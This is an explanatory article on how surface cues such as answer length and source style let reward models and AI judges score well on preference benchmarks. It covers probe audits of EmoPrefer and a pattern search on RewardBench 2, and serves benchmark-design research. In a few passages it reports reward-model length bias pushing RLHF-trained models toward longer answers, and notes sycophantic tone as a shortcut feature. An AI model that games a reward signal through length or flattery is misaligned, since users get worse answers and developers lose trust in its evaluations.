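# Shortcuts in preference benchmarks for AI models and how dataset design can reduce them

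## What a preference benchmark measures and what counts as a shortcut

A preference benchmark tests models that judge other models' writing. Each item contains a prompt and two answers to it, called a preference pair. The answer labelled "better" is the chosen answer, and the other is the rejected answer. The model being tested sees the prompt and both answers, but not the label, and has to pick the chosen answer.

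These benchmarks test two kinds of model, reward models and judges. A reward model gives each answer a number for its quality. A judge is any model that picks the better of two answers. Many judges are general-purpose language models prompted to compare answers, but a reward model also serves as a judge when someone compares its scores for two answers. The boundary between the two kinds has blurred. The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) distinguishes discriminative scorers, which return only a number, from generative reward models, some of which write a critique.

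Developers use reward models and AI judges where no exact checker exists. A program can compare a final answer in mathematics with the known result, or run unit tests on code. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) observes that developers fall back on learned rewards for proofs, partial credit and open-ended answers. The best-known use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model writes answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for reward models, also mentions filtering training data and best-of-N sampling, where a system writes N answers and the reward model selects one. Judges also replace people in evaluation. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes two models calibrated on human labels: a generative reward model for reinforcement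 learning and a judge for comparing systems. Developers recalibrated the judge periodically to keep its choices from drifting away from people's as the trained system changed.

### From scores to accuracy

Most reward models learn their scores from comparisons, through a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, the Bradley–Terry model puts the probability that A is the better one at

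P(A better than B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73, and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The loss for each training pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the formula assigns to the chosen answer, and training lowers the average loss. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to the score of every answer to one prompt would not change any probability. A score is therefore meaningful only in comparison with other scores for the same prompt.

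In *RM-Bench*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) used an existing reward model to score three answers about Schrödinger's cat. The correct answer, which says that the cat illustrates quantum superposition, scored 4.48. A copy with "entanglement" in place of "superposition", which makes it wrong, scored 4.47. A longer version of the wrong answer, with a closing remark on the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics, scored 4.66. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the correct answer has a 0.502 probability of being preferred to its wrong copy and a 0.455 probability of being preferred to the longer wrong answer.

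Accuracy is the share of pairs in which a reward model scores the chosen answer higher, regardless of the margin. The reward model above gets one of its two pairs right, so its accuracy is 50%, the expected result of random guessing. Chance accuracy depends on the format. Most of Malik and colleagues' benchmark sets one correct answer against three wrong ones, which lowers chance accuracy to 25% and leaves more room for competent models to score above it.

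Accuracy also does not show how a model reached its choices. A model could score 70% by reading every pair carefully or, if the longer answer wins 70% of the time in the dataset, by always choosing the longer answer.

### Labels from preference and labels from verification

The meaning of "better" in a preference benchmark depends on where the label came from. In some benchmarks, annotators choose the answer they prefer, and the score measures agreement with their choices. In others, the builders establish that one answer is right and the other wrong, and the score measures whether a model can tell them apart. Malik and colleagues sort existing benchmarks by this distinction and chose correctness for their own because they consider pairwise preferences subjective. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) likewise treats agreement with people and factual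 discrimination as separate tests of a judge.

Annotators introduce errors into preference labels. Nobody can write down precisely what people want from an answer, so preference data serves as what Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* calls "the proxy signal we use to tune our models". According to the RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, preferences drift during and after labelling, vary with context and framing, and can be circular on complex material, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A. A single choice also has to combine judgments of many qualities. An annotator in a hurry may pick the longer or tidier answer. The label then reflects that habit, and a judge with the same habit scores higher because of it.

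Even when every label is correct, the way a benchmark's answer pairs are built can make the labels correlate with something other than correctness. Liu and colleagues point out that builders often save money by taking the better answer from a strong language model and the worse one from a weak model. A reward model can then score well by recognising the strong model's style. For most of their own benchmark, they drew both answers from the same model and checked correctness with unit tests for code, known results for mathematics and human annotators for chat.

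"Verified" labels also vary in strictness. For the factuality part of *RewardBench 2*, researchers labeled an answer accurate or inaccurate when two language models, asked independently, agreed on it, and then spot-checked examples. Such a label is closer to a careful judgment than to a unit test result. Verification also limits what a benchmark can measure, because a checker can determine whether a sum is right but not which of two correct explanations is clearer.

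### Cues, shortcuts and where the method came from

A cue is a surface feature of an answer, such as its length, its headings or the recognisable style of the system that wrote it. A shortcut is a rule, such as "pick the longer answer", that predicts the label from a cue without the judgement the benchmark is meant to test. Usage varies, and *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (Ye, Zheng and Zhang, 2025) uses "shortcut" for the features themselves, including an agreeable tone and sycophancy.

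The method for exposing shortcuts comes from natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or leaves it open. For the large SNLI dataset, crowd workers read each premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It reached 67% accuracy, compared with 34% for always choosing the most common class. Much of this was due to the workers' habits. They tended to use "nobody" or "never" to write a contradiction, and apparently often made an entailed sentence by deleting words, which left it short. One of the leading models of the day, which read both sentences, scored 86.5% overall but 72.7% on the items that the simple classifier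 got wrong. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested ten datasets and clearly beat the most-common-class rule on six. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) showed that a dataset can contain shortcuts even when such a baseline fails. In its experiment, the label was hidden in a code split between premise and hypothesis, so that either half alone gave chance accuracy but the two together revealed the answer. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) still lists "nobody" and "never" among the words that mark a contradiction in SNLI.

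In preference benchmarks, the same weakness can distort training as well as leaderboards. Developers use the scores to choose a reward model, which they then use to train the next system. If the reward model favours length, training can make responses longer. *A Long Way to Go* (2023), a study of RLHF on three datasets, concluded that the technique relied "to a surprising extent" on optimising response length. Such shortcuts can also score well on the benchmarks themselves. In *Style over Substance* (2026), Yang, Ma and colleagues found that a predictor given only the length and source of each emotion description performed as well as fine-tuned judges, though they do not conclude that people's preferences are merely stylistic.

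### Three claims about length

"This benchmark has a length problem" can mean that length predicts the label, that a model uses length, or that length has nothing to do with quality, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

Counting pairs in the dataset shows whether length predicts the label. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a feature and a label as linked when the label's probability given the feature differs from its overall probability. If the longer answer is the chosen one in 65 of 100 pairs, length predicts the label. The score then can't be relied on as evidence of judgement, because a model could have got part of it by comparing lengths, though the count doesn't show that any particular model did.

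To show that a model uses length, researchers have to change the length, keep everything else fixed, and check whether the model's choice changes. Ravuru and Srivastava ran a similar test on language inference. They report that in the MNLI dataset, the word "never" is associated with the contradiction label (odds ratio 2.86), but this doesn't show whether a model trained on the data relies on the word. So they edited such features out of the text while preserving its meaning, and found that the model BERT relied on nine of ten features and RoBERTa on six. On sentiment data, they found cues that predicted the label but no sign that the models used them.

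Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found a wider split between models when they studied benchmarks in which a judge must identify the step of an AI agent's log that contains the error. In one set of 311 logs, the builders had planted each error, and the agent's written reasoning almost always stopped right after it, so naming the last step with reasoning was correct 99.7% of the time. When Xu and Gao filled the later steps with plausible reasoning, judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's labels lost between 31 and 99 percentage points, while general-purpose models that had never trained on those labels lost at most 9. Before the change, the fine-tuned judges had led GPT-4.1 by 41 points, so the leaderboard would have ranked models that depended on where the reasoning stopped above those that did not.

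The remaining claim, that length is irrelevant to quality, is the hardest to establish, and people often assume it. *Competency Problems* (2021) takes the strict position that in a language-understanding task no single feature should carry information about the label, so every simple correlation is spurious. Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, answered with a toy grammar in which a feature can correlate with a label that would stay the same if the feature changed, and can also affect the label without correlating with it. Length could easily do the latter. Suppose half the prompts call for a full explanation and half for a single line. The longer answer then wins half the time overall, although length matters in every pair. Eisenstein concludes that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the subject.

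The evidence on length supports Eisenstein's view. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 compare variants of its own answers with the originals. Pasting the same answer three times made it longer without adding information, and its win rate dropped below 50%. Asking for more detail raised the win rate, and asking for brevity lowered it. So length influenced this judge mainly through the information that came with it. The experiment can't show whether the extra information was useful to readers, because GPT-4 was both writer and judge.

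Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, used human labels instead. Two standard methods for suppressing the influence of length lowered their reward model's accuracy from 62% to 59% and 58%. On pairs they classed as length-sensitive, its failure rate rose from 19% to about 45%. They take this as a sign that length legitimately influences what people prefer. That is plausible but uncertain, because they sorted the pairs by the relation between the two answers' lengths, and the annotators may themselves have been biased toward long answers.

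Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, avoid that difficulty by holding correctness fixed. For school mathematics problems, they took a correct solution (171 words on average), a wrong one (184 words) and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). A reward model without length bias should prefer the correct solution to the wrong one equally often, padded or not, but none of the five they tested did. An older model favoured padding, while several newer ones, whose training data had been curated against verbosity, penalised it and could rank a concise wrong answer above a wordy right one. By this standard, length should make no difference when correctness is equal, though it may matter in other cases.

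*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) gives a general definition, under which a feature is spurious if, given the prompt and all the other listed features, expected true quality does not vary with it. Applying this definition requires knowledge of true quality. Preference labels alone cannot provide that, because a spurious feature and a relevant one can fit the same comparisons equally well. A relevant feature can still be a shortcut. If a benchmark is meant to test whether judges check facts, a judge that simply picks the longer answer has not checked them, even where longer answers are better on average. But removing a relevant feature also removes some quality, so anyone building a benchmark from preference labels has to decide, before balancing the data, for which prompts a longer answer should win.

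## Auditing a benchmark with predictors that cannot read the answers

Before deciding when a longer answer should win, a benchmark's builder needs to know how well a model could score using only length and other cues. They can estimate this with a content-blind probe, a simple predictor that receives facts about the answers, such as each one's length and which system wrote it, but not the answers themselves. If the probe scores as well as a judge that reads the answers, the judge's score is not evidence that reading them helped.

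In July 2026, Yang and colleagues ran such an audit on EmoPrefer, a preference dataset about emotion. Each item pairs a short video of a person with two AI-written descriptions of their emotional state, and a judge has to pick the description that human annotators preferred. Lian, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *EmoPrefer*, built the first release (V1) to see whether AI judges could take over these comparisons, which become expensive when many systems need ranking. A larger second release (V2) followed, and the emotion-recognition challenge MER2026 opened a track called MER-Prefer on predicting the preferences. The challenge's website, MER2026 (2026), calls this prediction "a critical component for training reward models in emotion understanding". A judge should need to watch the video to tell which description is accurate, so the task seems hard to pass by a shortcut.

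### Preparing the data

V2 contains 2,096 pairs of descriptions from seven sources, and one annotator labelled each pair. Yang and colleagues dropped the 471 pairs labelled "same", which left 1,625. The two descriptions in a pair always come from different sources, so a predictor given the sources can use them to distinguish the descriptions in every pair.

They split the data at random into five folds. In each of five rounds, they trained each predictor on four folds and used it to predict the labels in the fifth, so every pair got a prediction from a predictor that was not trained on its label. Probes and judges used the same folds.

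*Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (Brown, Yang and colleagues, 2025) makes the general case for fitting probes to the items that a benchmark will publish. A probe trained on separate data from the same process can find the biases of that process, but it can miss patterns that arose when the builders selected the final items. The paper covers questions about images and videos, and its main probe was a language model that was given the question but not the image or video.

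Training a probe also reveals more than asking an existing model to answer blind. Before training, the language model had nearly the same blind scores on the benchmark MMStar and the multiple-choice part of VSI-Bench, 24.2 and 25.5. Five-fold training added 5.4 points on MMStar and 13.6 on VSI-Bench, so the model learned much more from VSI-Bench's wording and answer patterns than from MMStar's.

Random folds can inflate a probe's score when items share material. VSI-Bench has several questions about each scene. When Brown and colleagues kept each scene's questions in one fold, the score of a second probe, built on hand-made features, fell from 43.0 to 38.8. The same could happen in a preference benchmark with several pairs per prompt, so their advice to report results for both random and grouped folds applies there too.

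### Fitting the probes and the judges

Yang and colleagues fitted three probes, all of them logistic regressions, which turn a weighted sum of features into a probability:

- The length probe has four features: the two character counts, their difference and the logarithm of their ratio.
- The source probe has fourteen, seven for each position in the pair, with a 1 for the source that wrote the description and a 0 for the others.
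- The combined probe has all eighteen.

A probe like this takes seconds to fit on an ordinary computer. Most of the audit's computing goes into the judges it is compared with. The text judge was Qwen2.5-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters, which received both descriptions but not the video. The audio-visual judge was Qwen2.5-Omni-7B, a related model that also received frames from the video and, in most configurations, the soundtrack. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned both on the preference labels. They kept the version of each judge that scored best on the held-out fold, which gives the judges an advantage over the probes.

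They also had to control for position, because on V1 a judge trained with the descriptions in a single order scored 79.7 when tested in one order and 30.9 in the other. For the audit, they trained the judges on both orders of every pair and averaged the two predictions at test time.

These scores are on EmoPrefer's metric, the weighted average F1 (WAF). A predictor can give two verdicts, "first description" and "second description". For each verdict, F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of such verdicts that are correct) and recall (the share of such labels that the predictor finds). WAF weights the two F1 values by the number of labels of each kind:

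WAF = 100 × (n₁/N × F1₁ + n₂/N × F1₂)

In V2, the first description won 1,000 times and the second 625 times. Tossing a coin gives a WAF of about 51. Always answering "first" is correct 61.5% of the time but gives a WAF of only 47, because the F1 for "second" is zero.

### Computing the source prior and the slices

The source prior is a still simpler rule: pick the description whose source has won more often. For each source g, Yang and colleagues computed

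π(g) = (training pairs that g won) / (training pairs in which g appeared)

and predicted that the description with the higher π would win. They recomputed π in each round from the four training folds, so that a pair's own label never contributed to its prediction. This precaution matters most when a benchmark has many sources. If a source appeared in only one pair, its win rate over the whole dataset would be 1 or 0, which is simply the label of that pair. In V2, a source appears about 460 times on average, so the leak would have been small. Brown and colleagues offer a quick test for such leaks: permute the labels of the held-out fold and check that none of its feature values change.

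The win rates in V2 ranged from 32% to 79%, and the prior matched the label in 1,073 of the 1,625 pairs, or 66%. Length doesn't explain the differences in win rate well, since the source with the longest descriptions won only 63% of its pairs.

Yang and colleagues then scored every predictor on the full set and on two slices. The length-matched slice contains the 310 pairs in which the two lengths differ by less than 15% of the longer one. The counter-stereotypical slice contains the 552 pairs in which the label contradicts the source prior. The table gives WAF scores for the main predictors.

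| Predictor | Full set (1,625) | Length-matched (310) | Counter-stereotypical (552) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length probe | 56.1 | 40.0 | 18.8 |
| Source probe | 65.5 | 63.6 | 6.5 |
| Combined probe | 65.8 | 64.4 | 9.8 |
| Source prior | 64.8 | 64.4 | 0.0 |
| Text judge | 66.5 | 65.6 | 20.4 |
| Audio-visual judge, 12 frames and sound | 66.8 | 65.3 | 27.5 |
| Audio-visual judge, 16 frames and sound | 67.2 | 64.9 | 31.2 |
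| Visual judge, 8 frames, no sound | 67.0 | 65.0 | 27.4 |
| Visual judge that writes its reasons first | 59.7 | 58.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B without fine-tuning | 64.3 | 64.8 | 36.5 |

On the full set, the combined probe scores within 1.5 points of the best judge. Nearly all of its score comes from the source, since length adds only 0.3 points to the source probe. Matching the lengths therefore barely changes the combined probe's score, which is still 64.4.

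The length probe scores only 40.0 on the length-matched slice, well below random guessing, probably because of the metric. When the lengths are nearly equal, the length features carry almost no information, so the probe defaults to the position that wins more often, and WAF gives low scores to one-sided verdicts. The source probe could also have learned that the first position wins more often, but the source prior ignores position and still scores 64.8, so position can't account for much of the source probe's score.

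### Intervals and paired tests

Yang and colleagues used a bootstrap to estimate how much these scores depend on the particular pairs in the dataset. They drew a new sample of the same size from the pairs in a slice, allowing repeats, and recomputed WAF. They did this 2,000 times and took the middle 95% of the results as the interval. On the full set, the interval runs from 63.2 to 68.2 for the combined probe, 64.1 to 68.9 for the text judge, and 64.4 to 69.1 for the 12-frame audio-visual judge. These intervals reflect the limited number of pairs, but not the variation that would come from retraining the judges with a different random seed.

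Overlapping intervals are weak evidence that two predictors are equally good, because both predictors answered the same pairs. McNemar's test, a paired test, accounts for this by taking only the pairs that exactly one predictor got right and checking whether they split more unevenly than coin tosses would. Yang and colleagues applied it to the judges on the length-matched slice. Only the text judge was right on 38 pairs, and only the 12-frame audio-visual judge was right on 37, which gives p = 1.00. Going from 12 to 16 frames, or from 12 frames with sound to 8 without, also made no detectable difference.

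These tests could have missed a modest benefit. With 75 disagreements among 310 pairs, one judge would have to be right on about 19 more pairs than the other, or six percentage points, for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. The text and audio-visual judges are also different models, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the video. The only evidence that the probes and judges perform equally well is that their intervals overlap.

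### Shuffling and swapping the sources

A probe's score could come from something other than the cue it was built to test, such as the position of the answers. To check this, Yang and colleagues shuffled the source identities among the pairs, keeping each pair's two sources together, and refitted the source probe. Each pairing of sources appeared as often as before, but the sources no longer went with the right labels. Over five shuffles, the probe's score fell from 65.5 to an average of 47.3. Always answering "first" would score almost exactly the same, so nearly everything the probe had learned came from the source information.

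In another check, they swapped the two source identities in each test pair without changing the combined probe. The probe's prediction changed in 45% of pairs, compared with 32% when they swapped the lengths instead. This confirms that source influences the probe more than length does, but it does not show how the annotators made their choices.

The judges were not told the source of each description, so the cue could help them only if it showed in the text. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify a description's source from its words and two-word phrases. It was right 99.5% of the time on held-out pairs, compared with 14.3% for guessing among seven sources. A benchmark builder who no longer knows which system wrote each answer can't fit a source probe, but can still check whether the answers fall into recognisable styles.

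Held-out predictions can also identify individual items that a probe can easily answer. Brown and colleagues used hand-written filters, based on patterns in the answers, to remove 54% of VSI-Bench. This lowered the score of a model fine-tuned on similar questions from 44.7 to 32.0 without the video and from 57.1 to 48.7 with it. The gap between the two scores widened from 12.4 to 16.7 points, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The filtering also changed the mix of question types. In a preference benchmark, such pruning can go too far, because deleting every pair that the source prior gets right would leave only pairs in which the cue points to the wrong answer.

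### Whether the judges followed the source

Judges and probes can score equally while choosing different answers, so it helps to look at the counter-stereotypical slice, the pairs whose labels go against the source prior. The fine-tuned judges scored between 20 and 42 WAF there, below the 50 or so expected from guessing. The text judge picked the description favoured by the prior in 79.7% of these pairs, and the 12-frame audio-visual judge did so in 73.0%. The text judge was right on about two-thirds of all pairs, so it must have been right on roughly nine in ten of the pairs where the label and the prior agreed. These results are hard to interpret, however, because a judge that rightly favours better sources would also do badly on pairs chosen because their labels go against the prior.

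Audio-visual judges followed the prior somewhat less than the text judge but had almost the same overall score. They must have lost about as much accuracy on the ordinary pairs as they gained on the counter-stereotypical ones. The differences in verdicts could be due to the video or to the change of model.

Of the fine-tuned judges, the one that wrote out its reasons followed the prior least often, at a rate of 59.4%. Yang and colleagues trained it on 2,633 explanations that compared the face, voice and events in a clip and had led to the correct label. Following the prior less often did not improve its choices, as it scored about seven points lower than the same model answering directly.

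Qwen2.5-Omni also picked the prior's favourite in 64% of the counter-stereotypical pairs. It had not been fine-tuned, so it could not have learned this from EmoPrefer's labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the model and the annotators prefer the same styles. But the model's and annotators' choices would also agree if some sources described emotions better, and the audit's appendix more cautiously notes that the result does not identify a common mechanism.

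### Splitting the reward into heads

Yang and colleagues adapted a training method to look for any signal left after removing length and source. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024) introduced the method in *ODIN* to stop language models from writing longer and longer answers to get higher scores from a reward model. They gave the reward model two outputs, or heads, one for length and one for quality. The training loss pushed the length signal into the length head, which they discarded before using the reward model to train a language model. At a given answer length, the resulting language models won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model.

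Yang and colleagues added a head for the source. Their reward for a description d is the sum of a content score, a length score and a source score:

r(d) = r_C(d) + r_L(d) + r_S(d)

The training loss has three parts:

L = L_BT + λ L_dec + λ_o L_orth

L_BT = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

L_dec = |ρ(r_C, length)| + |ρ(r_C, π)| − ρ(r_L, length) − ρ(r_S, π)

L_orth = |w_C · w_L| + |w_C · w_S|

L_BT is the Bradley–Terry loss, where σ turns the difference in scores into a probability. In L_dec, ρ is the correlation within a batch of training examples. This term falls when the content score is uncorrelated with length or the source prior, and when the other two heads track those cues closely. L_orth discourages the heads from using the same combination of internal features, where w is a head's weights. Both λ and λ_o were 1. At test time, only the content head scored the descriptions.

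In the text version, the correlations between the content score and the two cues fell below 0.1. The content head scored 50.5 on the full set, 50.5 on the length-matched slice and 52.9 on the counter-stereotypical slice, all close to chance. With λ set to zero, the same architecture scored 61.3 on the full set. The audio-visual content head scored 46.2 on the full set and 58.4 on the counter-stereotypical slice. It had begun to predict against the prior, matching the prior's prediction in only 42.4% of the counter-stereotypical pairs, so the higher score does not indicate better judgement.

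One explanation is that the labels reflect little beyond the style of the sources. The other is that the method removed information about real quality along with the cue. If one system is better than the rest at recognising emotions, its win rate will be high for that reason, and L_dec will penalise the content head for giving that system's descriptions the high scores they deserve. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this possibility.

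The test's design makes it hard to decide between the two explanations. Once length and source are removed, a predictor must judge whether a particular description fits its video. The text version has no video input, so it would score near chance even if every annotator had watched each clip carefully. The audio-visual version has that input, but its control, a single head without the decorrelation term, scored only 50.6 on the length-matched slice, so it had learned no usable signal there even before decorrelation removed anything. Source-balanced pairing, in which each source wins equally often against every other, would test the explanations more directly, because favouring the better source would no longer help.

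### The organisers' result and later entries

The challenge organisers, Lian, Jia and colleagues (2026), interpreted their results differently. In *MER 2026*, they tested six models without fine-tuning on 379 new pairs, keeping only pairs on which the annotators had reached a consensus. Qwen2.5-Omni scored highest, with a WAF of 78.74. They took this as a sign of "a strong correlation between human preferences and the multimodal cues" in the videos, and concluded that a judge needs all the modalities.

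The baselines give that conclusion little support. Qwen2.5-VL, which receives the video without its sound, scored 76.77. The two models' accuracies, 78.89% and 77.84%, differ by four pairs out of 379, and the models differ in more than their access to sound. At the low end, Video-LLaVA and LLaMA-VID both scored 36.76 with an accuracy of 53.03%. A model would get exactly these two numbers if it gave the same verdict on every pair and that verdict were right for 201 of them. These two models therefore probably chose the same position every time, so the gap between their scores and Qwen2.5-Omni's can't measure the value of the video. None of the six baselines was a text-only judge or a content-blind probe.

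The audit does not refute the organisers either. Its main results are for V2, where Qwen2.5-Omni scored 64.3 and the source prior 64.8. The audit also covered V1, which contains only pairs on which three annotators agreed. On its 563 pairs without ties, the length probe and the source probe each scored 79.7. But V1 has two sources, and only one pair has descriptions of similar length, so the effects of length and source cannot be separated there. There are no probe scores for the 379 test pairs. The organisers presumably know which systems wrote those descriptions, and could fit the same probes in minutes.

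*Learning to Prefer Reliably* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the track's sixth-placed entry, which combined three judges fine-tuned with extra, deliberately wrong descriptions. The entry scored 91.30 on the same 379 pairs, well above the organisers' baselines, but only 69.17 on the 515 pairs of a second test stage. Without fine-tuning, the eight-billion-parameter model MiniCPM-o scored 87.34 on the first set, 66.13 on the second and 61.53 on V1. Much of the entry's first score therefore required no training on preferences. A single model's score can also differ by 26 points between two sets whose annotators agreed on the labels, so a probe score from one release is a poor guide to the score on another.

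On V1, the combined system scored 80.31, and a single judge in *EmoGavel* (Huang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) scored 79.75. Both scores are close to the probes' 79.7, but the comparison is uneven because the probes learned from V1 labels and the judges trained on V2. The more successful source won 449 of the 563 pairs (79.8%), so a judge that always preferred that source would score about the same. The judges' scores on the other 114 pairs would help show whether they did this.

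The deliberately wrong descriptions are better evidence that judges can respond to content. Huang, Li and their co-authors took a preferred description and had a language model change one detail, such as "criticism or concern" to "empathy or reassurance". Both versions come from the same source and, for most kinds of error, are nearly the same length. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-Omni scored 83.3 when the emotion was reversed, but only 49.3 when its intensity was wrong and 51.8 when the description contradicted the evidence in the video. The combined system scored 96.2, 77.0 and 75.5 respectively.

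These pairs can have shortcuts too. In the example above, the altered text still mentions a tense voice and a serious expression, so a careful reader might spot the mismatch without the video. A fourth kind of error deletes a piece of evidence from the description. The wrong version is then always shorter, so always picking the longer description would get every such pair right.

A judge can also choose the right description without knowing what is wrong with the other. In the *EmoGavel* experiments, a judge trained on these pairs scored 94.3 when the emotion was reversed. When asked to name the wrong words, it produced text whose overlap with the actual error was only 35 out of 100. The judge had not been trained to name errors, and the overlap rose to 92 after such training, so the low figure may partly reflect an unfamiliar task. Still, the preference score alone did not reveal that the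 judge did poorly at naming errors.

### What probe parity proves

The audit shows that a predictor can score in the mid-sixties on V2 without watching a video or reading a description. A judge that scores in that range may have checked the descriptions against the video, but its score is not evidence that it did. A ranking of judges with such scores is therefore weak evidence of which one checks them best.

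The probes read the source from a record, while the judges had to infer it from the writing, so the probes' results don't show how the judges reached their scores. A classifier trained to identify the source from the text does so easily, and the judges' verdicts on the counter-stereotypical pairs tend to follow the source. The judges could be recognising a familiar style or responding to qualities that are more common in some sources than in others. As with length, changing a description's style while keeping its content would distinguish these explanations.

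Parity also doesn't show how much the labels depend on the videos' content. Before Lian and colleagues discarded disagreements from V1, two annotators agreed on about 69% of pairs, not counting ties. If agreement on V2 would have been similar, its single-annotator labels contain a good deal of noise, and even a judge that watched every video closely might not score much higher than a probe at 65.8.

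A low probe score would not have shown that the benchmark was free of shortcuts, because a stronger probe, or one given a different cue, might score higher. On MMMU, a benchmark of college-level questions about images, Brown and colleagues' text-only model did not improve after training on the other folds. But GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, answered 52.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, apparently using knowledge from its earlier training.

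## Finding other cues and testing whether models rely on them

A content-blind probe can test only the cues someone thought to give it. Length and source are obvious candidates, but stock phrases or punctuation habits may also correlate with the label. UNMASK, which Ravuru and Srivastava published in August 2026, searches for such patterns automatically. They designed it for text classifiers and then ran its search on RewardBench 2.

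### Searching for patterns with a language model

In the first step of the search, GPT-4o reads the examples in batches of 40, with the labels hidden so that it can't choose patterns to fit them. For each batch, it proposes up to five surface patterns and writes each one as a line of Python code that returns true or false for any text. For example, a rule for long answers would check whether the text has more than 300 words.

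Writing the rules as code makes the counts exact and repeatable. Ravuru and Srivastava also had three language models look for the patterns directly. The best, Qwen3-32B, agreed with the code in 94% of cases overall, but in only 85% of cases where a pattern combined several conditions.

GPT-4o's code can contain mistakes, so UNMASK runs each rule on the batch it came from. Qwen3-32B compares the results with the rule's description, GPT-4o rewrites faulty rules, and the program merges near-duplicates. On the language-inference dataset MNLI, these steps reduced 625 proposals to 172 distinct rules.

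UNMASK then tests each rule against each label. Suppose that in a preference benchmark, *a* chosen and *b* rejected answers match a rule, while *c* chosen and *d* rejected answers do not. The odds ratio for "chosen" is

OR = (a / b) / (c / d)

A value of 1 means no association, and a value above 1 means that matching answers are more likely to be chosen. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of an association at least this strong if the rule and the label were unrelated.

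Testing 172 MNLI rules against three labels takes 516 tests, and about 26 of those would fall below the usual 5% threshold by chance even if no rule had any real association. UNMASK therefore uses the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last position *k* at which the p-value is at most 0.05 × k/m, and keeps the first *k* results. On average, no more than about 5% of the results it keeps should be false alarms.

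A rule must also have an odds ratio of at least 1.5 and match at least five examples. It must then pass again on the 30% of the data held out from the search. UNMASK then drops any rule that matches over 90% of the examples with a given label, because such a rule may be part of the label's definition. It also drops rules with a precision below 0.35, where precision is the share of matching examples that carry the label.

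Proposing and repairing the rules for MNLI cost $2.42 in model fees, so most builders could afford the search. Its main limit is that it can find only shortcuts that a line of code can express. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that it misses shortcuts based on topic or style. The strongest cue in EmoPrefer is a source's recognisable style, and the search could detect only fragments of it, such as a phrase that one system favours.

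### The construction of RewardBench 2

Malik and colleagues assembled 1,865 prompts in six subsets. About 70% of the prompts are previously unreleased questions that people had asked chatbots. In every subset except Ties, each prompt has one chosen answer and three rejected ones.

| Subset | Prompts | Chosen answer | Rejected answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | Accurate, according to two language models | Inaccurate; some come from models told to insert subtle errors |
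| Precise IF (instruction following) | 160 | Obeys an added constraint, such as avoiding the letter "u" | Break the constraint |
| Math | 183 | Correct | Incorrect |
| Safety | 450 | Declines a request that a model should not fulfil | Comply with the request |
| Focus | 495 | Responds to the prompt | Respond to altered versions of the prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Several correct answers | Several incorrect answers |

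Ties contains questions such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model does well on these if it scores every correct answer above every incorrect one and the gap between the two groups is larger than the spread among the correct answers.

The builders verified every item in the Math and Safety subsets by hand and used small programs to check the constraints in Precise IF. For Focus, they checked the method of altering the prompts but not every item.

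### What the search found

Ravuru and Srivastava ran the search separately on each subset. The table gives one rule from each subset and the base rate, which is the share of all answers with the label in question.

| Subset | Rules that passed | Example | Label | Odds ratio | Precision | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | 163 | Over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 0.82 | 0.75 |
| Safety | 61 | Apologetic wording | Chosen | 25.5 | 0.89 | 0.25 |
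| Math | 4 | "let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 0.86 | 0.25 |
| Factuality | 3 | Markdown section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 0.47 | 0.25 |
| Ties | 195 | Much longer than the prompt | Rejected | 2.00 | 0.84 | Varies |
| Precise IF | 0 | None | – | – | – | – |

A rule's precision is hard to interpret without the base rate of the label it predicts. In Focus, 75% of answers are labeled "rejected", so calling every answer "rejected" would be right 75% of the time. The 300-word rule's precision is only seven percentage points higher. In Factuality, the headers rule has a precision of 0.47, but that is almost twice the base rate for chosen answers.

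Length is still a strong cue in the Focus figures, because being short changes an answer's chance of rejection more than being long does. For an answer over 300 words, the odds of rejection are 0.82/0.18, or about 4.6. Dividing by the odds ratio of 6.39 gives odds of 0.71 for shorter answers, a 42% chance of rejection. An answer of 300 words or fewer is therefore the chosen one about 58% of the time, more than double the base rate. The same figures imply that about one answer in six is that short.

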